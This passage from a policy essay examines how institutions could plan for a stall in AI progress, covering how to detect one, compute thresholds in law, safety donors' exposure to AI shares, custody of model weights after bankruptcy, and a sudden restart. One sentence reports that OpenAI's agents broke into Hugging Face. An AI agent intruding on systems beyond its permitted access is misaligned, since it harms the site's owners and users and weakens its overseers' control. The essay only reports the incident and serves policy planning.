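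Suppose that of the 1,000 person-years in the example, 690 go to short timelines, 309 to medium timelines and one to stalls. With logarithmic returns, the next person-year would do more than 25 times as much good on stalls as on short timelines. With square-root returns, it would do about as much good on either. So a person who accepts that stalls have a fifth of the leverage and a fifth of the probability of short timelines may still do best by working on stalls, if almost nobody else does.

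People who make the leverage argument don't claim everyone should follow it. Greenblatt recommends short timelines for "most people". Delaney thinks employees of AI companies should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on the probabilities. Cotton-Barratt suggested a portfolio of separate efforts for early and late arrival, because one strategy may not handle both well.

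Nobody knows how the field divides its effort, and Delaney suggests that someone analyse it. tlevin suspects the division may be close to the adjusted shares in the table above, while a reader of *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* has the impression that people badly neglect medium and long timelines. None of them discusses how much work goes to stalls.

### Waiting until a stall is visible

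The argument from option value is stronger than most of the others. Anyone writing a stall scenario in 2026 has to guess why progress stops and how capable AI is when it does, and the OECD's guess about capability was out of date before it was published. If progress does stop, planners will know both. Banks, ministries and consultancies will then have an obvious reason to write their own stall scenarios, and AI safety groups may have little to add.

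However, waiting works only if people can do the work quickly once they need it. Delaney makes an exception for efforts such as community building, which take years and can't be rushed at the end. The same goes for training people to understand both AI and corporate debt. In an earlier paper on when to do work on existential risks, Ord argued that some kinds of work are most valuable when done early, including "course setting", or working out where later efforts should go. Writing a scenario is a way to do this that takes fairly little effort.

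Planners may also be slow to notice a stall, because tests can run out of hard tasks and companies can keep their best models to themselves. Most experts might not agree that progress had stopped until after a year of disappointing releases, and a scenario begun then would take another six months to write, by which time a financial crash could be over.

If the AI safety community waits until a stall begins to plan for one, it might also find that its donors have just lost much of their wealth. Forethought expects the community to be fairly rich if AI arrives soon, because of its investments in leading AI companies, but warns that an AI winter could cause the value of such companies to crash.

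Some choices also come before the stall. A government that has signed a 20-year electricity contract can't use a scenario written after demand has collapsed. For commitments like this, there is no value in waiting until AI stops improving to think about a stall.

The level at which AI stops improving is the hardest detail to guess and the easiest to fill in later, so planners could leave it adjustable in a scenario. They could already work out who would owe money to whom, which contracts would be hard to cancel, and which officials would have to act in the first few months.

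## Decisions left unexamined

People are already making some of the decisions that a stall in AI progress would test. For example, a legislature that regulates models by how much computing power was used to train them has partly decided which models its law would cover if progress stopped. Evaluators, donors, bankruptcy courts and governments face similar choices, and hardly anyone has worked through what those choices would involve if progress stalled.

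### Telling a stall from a pause

Nobody has the job of announcing that AI has stopped improving. Investors and ministries would probably rely on the few groups that measure progress, such as METR, Epoch AI and Britain's AI Security Institute. When these groups look for a change of pace, they mostly look for acceleration.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. With moderate noise in the data, their method detected the change within two to three months. But it also detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none, so they recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

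If a stall detector had the same 38% rate of false alarms, most of its alarms would be false. Suppose it caught every real stall, and progress had a 5% chance of stalling in a given year. When the alarm went off, the chance of a real stall would be 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.38), or about 12%.

The method would also need changes before it could detect stalls. It relies mainly on models that set a new record, and there are none in a stall, so the data would end. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids this in one version of its analysis by carrying the best score forward from day to day. However, only two of the eight curves it fits to the data could show progress slowing, because five can only bend upwards and one is a straight line.

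*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) makes the opposite choice and fits S-shaped curves to METR's data. It predicts a plateau in the near future unless there are significant breakthroughs. An S-curve always levels off, so this prediction came partly from the choice of curve. The paper appeared in February, three months before METR added Claude Mythos Preview, whose time horizon was too long for the test to measure reliably.

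At least one warning of an AI slowdown has already proved to be a false alarm. In November 2024, *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* (Sparks, 2024) reported mounting evidence that the era of explosive growth might be ending, because training on ever larger datasets was bringing smaller gains. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* later found that progress had accelerated by 90% in April 2024. Sparks may have been right that one method was becoming less effective, but developers had found another in reasoning models.

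One year of flat scores probably isn't enough to establish a stall, judging by the scores that Ho and colleagues publish for notable models. GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023, and a year later the best model on their list, Claude 3 Opus, scored 1.67. At the average pace of that period, the gain would have been about 0.35. But by October 2024 the best score was 2.16, so anyone who had declared a stall that March would soon have been wrong. GPT-4 was so far ahead that other developers needed a year to catch up, and another big leap could produce the same pattern. A flat year is a good reason to investigate, but two would be much better evidence of a stall.

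Several other things can look like a stall from outside:

| Why no better model has appeared | What would help to show it |
|---|---|
| Progress has stalled | Hard tasks stay unsolved for well over a year, although companies still spend heavily on research |
| Researchers are between two advances | Very little, until the next advance arrives |
| Companies are keeping better models to themselves | Measurements inside the companies keep improving |
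| Companies have agreed to slow down | Research takes a smaller share of their computing power |
| The tests are inadequate | Harder tests or bigger test budgets reveal gains |

The AI Security Institute points out that AI systems use more computing power on longer tasks, so a fixed test budget runs out on the longest tasks first. An evaluator whose funding stayed level could therefore record a plateau while the models kept improving. Bad questions can have a similar effect. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a review of widely used tests in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% to 42%.

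Hidden progress is harder to rule out. According to METR, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers move faster. During an apparent stall, a company with a secret lead would have the same reason to stay quiet, while a company with nothing new would have a reason, at least until its next funding round, to hint that it was holding something back.

Companies have begun to offer some data that would help. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) publishes Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first phase of training. OpenAI had published its own record a month earlier. But the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later phase that teaches models to solve problems and write code, so loss could level off while models became more useful. Anthropic's *Measurements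 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three more measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power.

The last of these could distinguish a stall from a deliberate slowdown. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give an example in which capabilities research takes 66% of a company's computing power in normal times and 20% during an agreed slowdown. If a company still reported about 66% but had made no progress after two years, a stall would be more likely than a slowdown. Dean and Larsen warn that companies could cheat on a basic version of such reports, but think stronger audits could keep the error to around 6%.

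Some warning signs might come before any change in test scores. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together use less than half of the world's AI computing power, which lets them grow faster than chip production until they use most of it. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* suggests watching whether spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically, whether people use AI for longer tasks, and whether a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models arrives about once a year. These signs are meant to distinguish a fast future from a slow one in which AI still improves. In the slow one, breakthroughs come only every few years, so the field could look stalled most of the time even though it is still progressing.

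If AI progress stalled, researchers inside a company would probably know first, then its executives and large investors, and energy ministries perhaps a year after that. Unlike a list of indicators, a dated scenario would show this order and what each group might do in the meantime, such as an executive selling shares or a ministry signing a contract for a gas plant. It would also help each group decide how sure of a stall it needs to be before acting. A ministry could sensibly delay a 20-year contract on a 30% chance of a stall, whereas a safety institute shouldn't dismiss its staff even at 70%.

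### Rules that depend on progress

Legislators and companies often use a numerical threshold to decide which AI systems need special safeguards. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Such a rule works best while the most dangerous models are also those trained with the most computing power.

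During a stall, models trained with less compute may still catch up with the most capable ones. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, after about 15 months a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using less than 10^25, and the new model would fall below the European threshold. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but it has to find out about them first.

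The estimate is very rough, ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. It might also not hold in a stall. If progress stopped because researchers had run out of ideas, the compute requirement might only halve each year, and the same drop would take more than three years. If it stopped because investors wouldn't pay for larger training runs, researchers would have a strong incentive to improve small models, and the requirement could keep falling quickly. Regulators therefore need to know the cause of a stall to judge how long their thresholds will last.

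Part of this problem already exists without a stall. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations, and treats this as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replies that the most capable models could still have used more. But if most of the computing power that matters is below the monitored level, a stall at the frontier would do little to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

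Other triggers would fail in different ways. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy concerns AI doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company decided in November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. In a stall, the pace would fall to almost nothing, but the models that had caused the concern would be as capable as before. The company would have to decide whether the extra safeguards were meant to address the pace or the models.

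OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that each company set limits based partly on pretraining loss and cross each one only after reaching a safety milestone. Kaplan supports working on shared measures of this kind. But the incentive to reach a milestone is permission to build a better model, so a company that can't build one loses that incentive and might put off the safety work, even while hundreds of millions of people use its current models.

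The Carnegie Endowment (2025) discusses rules that apply to a developer as a whole. Its annual spending on research or computing power could trigger them, for example. These rules would cover risks that no single model creates, such as sabotage by an insider. They would also still apply once efficient small models arrived, as long as a big spender had built them. But a developer that cut its research budget and kept selling its existing products could fall outside the rules in the first year of a stall. Legislators could prevent this by keeping a developer under the rules for as long as it offers a model it built while covered.

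People disagree about how a plateau would affect the politics of AI. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, expects complacency. With few alarming new systems, politicians would lose interest in regulation, and companies would press them to remove safeguards to restart progress. Voters and officials might also stop trusting people who had warned of rapidly growing risks. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) is more hopeful, arguing that a slowdown would give regulators time to define harms more precisely and write better standards, without a flood of new models causing unexpected problems.

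Neither prediction has been tested, because progress sped up. Both could come true, but for different risks. The public could still care about AI if progress slowed. "Slow Burn", for example, has populist parties campaigning against AI in 2030. Voters who have lost junior office jobs, or whose children depend on AI companions, may well want new laws. Support for rules against AI takeover or AI-designed weapons would be easier to lose, because it depends more on warnings about systems that don't exist yet. A scenario that followed one bill through a parliament during a stall could show which clauses lobbyists would attack first and which ones ministers would still defend.

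### Money for safety research

Donors who want to reduce the risks from AI have to choose how fast to spend. Many of them hold AI shares, so a stall could take away much of their money just as companies were laying off safety staff. "Slow Burn" covers this in one sentence, which states that investment cutbacks have constrained safety research. The Government Office for Science doesn't explain whether companies or donors made the cuts, but still gives the scenario 4 out of 5 for security.

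Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. Its Public Benefit Fund, its employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts all consist of shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) estimates that these shares were worth about $144 billion in total at the closing price on 23 November. If the price fell 80% from there, they would be worth about $29 billion. Only part of this money will go to AI safety. The estimate leaves out the founders' separate promises to give away 80% of their own shares, which Anthropic's filing calls "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

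Established funders may be exposed too. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who founded Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. This deals with the conflict of interest, but if the nonprofit still holds the shares, the money available for grants depends on the share price.

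Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value those companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, to help investigate. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public.

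Some donors accept this exposure on purpose, as Epoch AI does with its own AI shares. This strategy, called mission hedging, gives them more money if progress is fast and their work is most needed, and less otherwise. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose 80% of their value within two years. One commenter on a draft quotes Claude's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. A comment on donors' exposure suggests that a crash may not matter much, because funding would then be worth much less.

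A small example shows how much depends on that last point. A donor has $100 million in AI shares and supports safety groups that cost $20 million a year. After the first year's payment, the shares have a 10% chance of falling by 80% and otherwise rise by 20%. The donor considers three plans:

- **Steady:** pay $20 million and leave the rest in shares.
- **Fast:** pay $40 million, which the groups use to double their permanent staff.
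- **Reserve:** pay $20 million, and move another $40 million from shares into cash.

| Plan | Left if shares rise | Left after a crash | Time the groups could continue after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | $96 million | $16 million | 10 months |
| Fast | $72 million | $12 million | under 4 months |
| Reserve | $88 million | $48 million | 2 years 5 months |

Spending faster makes the problem worse here, because the groups have twice as many salaries to pay and the donor has less left. It would be different if the donor spent the extra money on something that didn't need further support, or gave the groups several years' funding in advance and they kept it in cash.

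The reserve costs $8 million if there is no crash and saves $32 million if there is one. Weighted by probability, the cost is 0.9 × $8 million = $7.2 million and the saving is 0.1 × $32 million = $3.2 million. The reserve is therefore worth having if a dollar does at least 7.2 ÷ 3.2 = 2.25 times as much good after a crash as it does without one.

It might well do so if other donors hold the same shares. The whole field would then have six times as much money without a crash as with one (1.2 ÷ 0.2). If each doubling of funding adds the same amount of good, a dollar would do six times as much good after a crash as without one, provided the work was equally important. So the donor should build the reserve if safety work in a stalled world is at least 2.25 ÷ 6, or about 38%, as important as in a world where progress continues. The donor should therefore stay in shares if the figure is one fifth,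 as invented for the earlier example about leverage, but sell if it is one half.

Donors therefore have a financial reason to estimate how much leverage they would have in a stalled world, and a scenario is one of the few ways to do that. The example also treats a crash and a stall as the same event. Share prices could collapse because investors had paid too much, even while AI kept improving. Safety work would then be as important as ever, and the case for a reserve would be stronger.

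Many donors can't follow the third plan yet. Canelakes reports that most holders of Anthropic shares face a lock-up of up to 180 days and the founders one of up to a year, though some of these restrictions could end sooner. If prices fell before then, these donors would have been unable to sell in time. Groups that expect their gifts can at least avoid hiring permanent staff until the money arrives. Once the lock-up ends, employees who give through donor-advised funds could keep cash there as a reserve, since these funds have no annual payout requirement. Holding on to money, which critics often dislike about these funds, could be useful in a stall.

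### When an AI company fails

If a developer runs out of money, a bankruptcy court and the company's creditors will decide much of what happens to its models. The most valuable model may be a single set of weights that anybody with the right computers can copy and run. Lawyers have begun to write about such cases, mostly from the point of view of lenders and buyers.

An American court would first have to establish what the company owns, because all its property goes into the bankruptcy estate, the pool available to pay creditors. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, explains that ownership is difficult to establish for AI because a product may combine the company's own code with licensed data, other firms' model weights and rented infrastructure. Another law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, adds that a bankrupt company often controls its changes to a model but not the model it started from.

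Selling the assets is no easier. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* notes that licences may forbid a transfer without consent and that some sales may need clearance from regulators. It treats the liquidation of Builder.ai's parent company as the first prominent AI insolvency of the current cycle. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* warns that a court-approved sale of user data may not override European or Californian privacy law, so a buyer could pay for conversations it isn't allowed to use.

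These analyses mainly cover who may own what, and less often who guards the weights while ownership is in dispute. Good security needs skilled people, who will look for other jobs once their pay is in doubt. The weights may be on servers whose owner is also a creditor. A bankruptcy trustee mainly has to raise money, which might mean selling copies to several buyers instead of one. That could benefit creditors most while making it harder to keep a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it.

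Safety commitments would be weak protection. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force in the United States, since courts judge negligence by what a reasonable company would do. But lawsuits deter only companies that can pay. Lawfare explains that a firm's liability is in effect capped at what it owns, and its victims bear the rest of the loss. A bankrupt developer has very little left after its debts. Its published safety policy probably wouldn't bind a buyer of its model weights either, unless the sale contract repeated it.

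A stall would make such a failure more dangerous in one respect, because the failed developer's weights would stay close to the best available. While models improve quickly, a second-rank developer's weights lose most of their value within a year or two of its failure. In both "Slow Burn" and "A Bright Winter", start-ups collapse while the largest companies survive, so the weights on sale would come from firms that had fewer security staff even before they failed.

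The data centres would change hands too. The Compute Law Blog describes how losses could spread from a company that rents out AI chips and has borrowed against them. If the chips lose value and its customers pay less, the company could stop paying rent to the owner of its building, and investors who bought a share of that rent would lose money as well. Official stress tests could estimate those losses, but not who would end up with the chips. A fire sale could give small developers, foreign buyers or criminals more computing power than they could have afforded before.

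A government could settle several of these matters in advance. It could require large developers to set aside money to guard their weights for, say, a year after insolvency, and give a public body the right to approve any buyer. It could also require the buyer to take on the seller's safety commitments along with the model. A written scenario would test whether a year was long enough and whether the public body would have anyone qualified to judge buyers.

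### When progress resumes

After a few years of stalled AI progress, a finance minister looking for savings may ask why the government still pays for an institute that tests frontier AI. The institute would have to answer that progress might start again, and that a late breakthrough could surprise institutions, a risk described in the outlook to 2040 for "Slow Burn". The outlook leaves open whether organisations would use the extra time to prepare.

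Leicht gives two reasons why the restart could be faster than anything before it. First, chips, energy supplies and trained people would keep accumulating during the plateau, and a new method could use all of them at once, as if language models had first appeared when computing power was a hundred times cheaper. Second, people would already have connected AI to their email, hospitals and payment systems, and could switch to a much more powerful model almost overnight. When ChatGPT appeared, hardly anything depended on it, so its early faults did little harm.

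The hardware part of this argument is weaker for a short stall. If the cost of computing power halves every two years, it falls only to a quarter during a four-year stall and takes about 13 years to fall a hundredfold. Idle data centres could lower the cost further, since developers might buy or rent them for a fraction of what they cost to build. But existing adoption has a strong effect even after a short stall, because a software update can reach hundreds of millions of users in a day.

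Forethought is more optimistic. In its 2035 case, governments and companies have had a decade to get used to AI at roughly today's level. It expects them to be better equipped to adopt more advanced systems, and to have better AI tools for making decisions. This expectation is plausible for everyday uses but less reassuring for a new kind of AI, because new methods can bring new risks, as Leicht also notes, and ways of making one kind of system safe may not work on the next.

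A government therefore needs to keep the abilities that take longest to rebuild. Leicht recommends giving regulators expertise, tools and access to what companies are doing, with support from independent researchers and evaluators. For a stall, this could mean a small permanent team, a stock of test tasks that no current model can solve, and a legal right to see internal results. At the $320,000 per person in Forethought's budget, 20 people would cost $6.4 million a year. That is a small amount for a national government, but small budgets with no obvious purpose are easy to cut.

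A scenario could help protect such a team by giving it something to do. For example, the team could rehearse the first month after a breakthrough, including who calls the company, who may delay a release and what evidence they would need. It would also need to know where a breakthrough might come from. "Slow Burn" suggests that China could overtake the United States during a slowdown, and a right to inspect American or British companies would then be of limited use.

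### What ordinary planning already covers

An official could object that none of this needs a stall scenario. Governments already plan for failed suppliers, recessions and technological surprises, and one plan that works for all of them is better than a separate plan for each. The Government Office for Science says its existing scenarios can support contingency planning. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience also supports this objection, since institutions that adapt well don't need to guess which future will come.

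This objection applies to most of the decision about restarted progress. A team that can assess unfamiliar AI is useful whether progress is fast, slow or interrupted, which is why Leicht recommends building capacity. The objection also applies to much of the decision about donations. Any competent adviser would tell a charity not to keep all its money in one industry, and the charity could follow that advice without knowing why AI shares might fall. Only the size of its reserve depends on what safety work could achieve in a stall.

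Ordinary planning covers only some of the consequences of an AI company failing. A hospital can prepare to lose its AI supplier as it would any other supplier, and central banks know how to study lenders' losses. But ordinary insolvency plans assume that a company's assets become safer to ignore as the business winds down. Model weights stay as dangerous as they were, and someone could carry them out of the building on a storage drive. Custody of the weights therefore needs its own plan, though a stall is only one of the events that could create this problem.

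General planning leaves most open how to recognize a stall and how to set legal thresholds. A contingency plan begins when someone decides that the contingency has arrived, but nobody has agreed on what evidence would show a stall or who would judge it. General resilience planning also doesn't help a legislature decide which numerical threshold to put in a law, or whether the law should still cover a developer that has stopped doing research. Both decisions require a fairly detailed account of which models improve, which don't, and who can see the difference.
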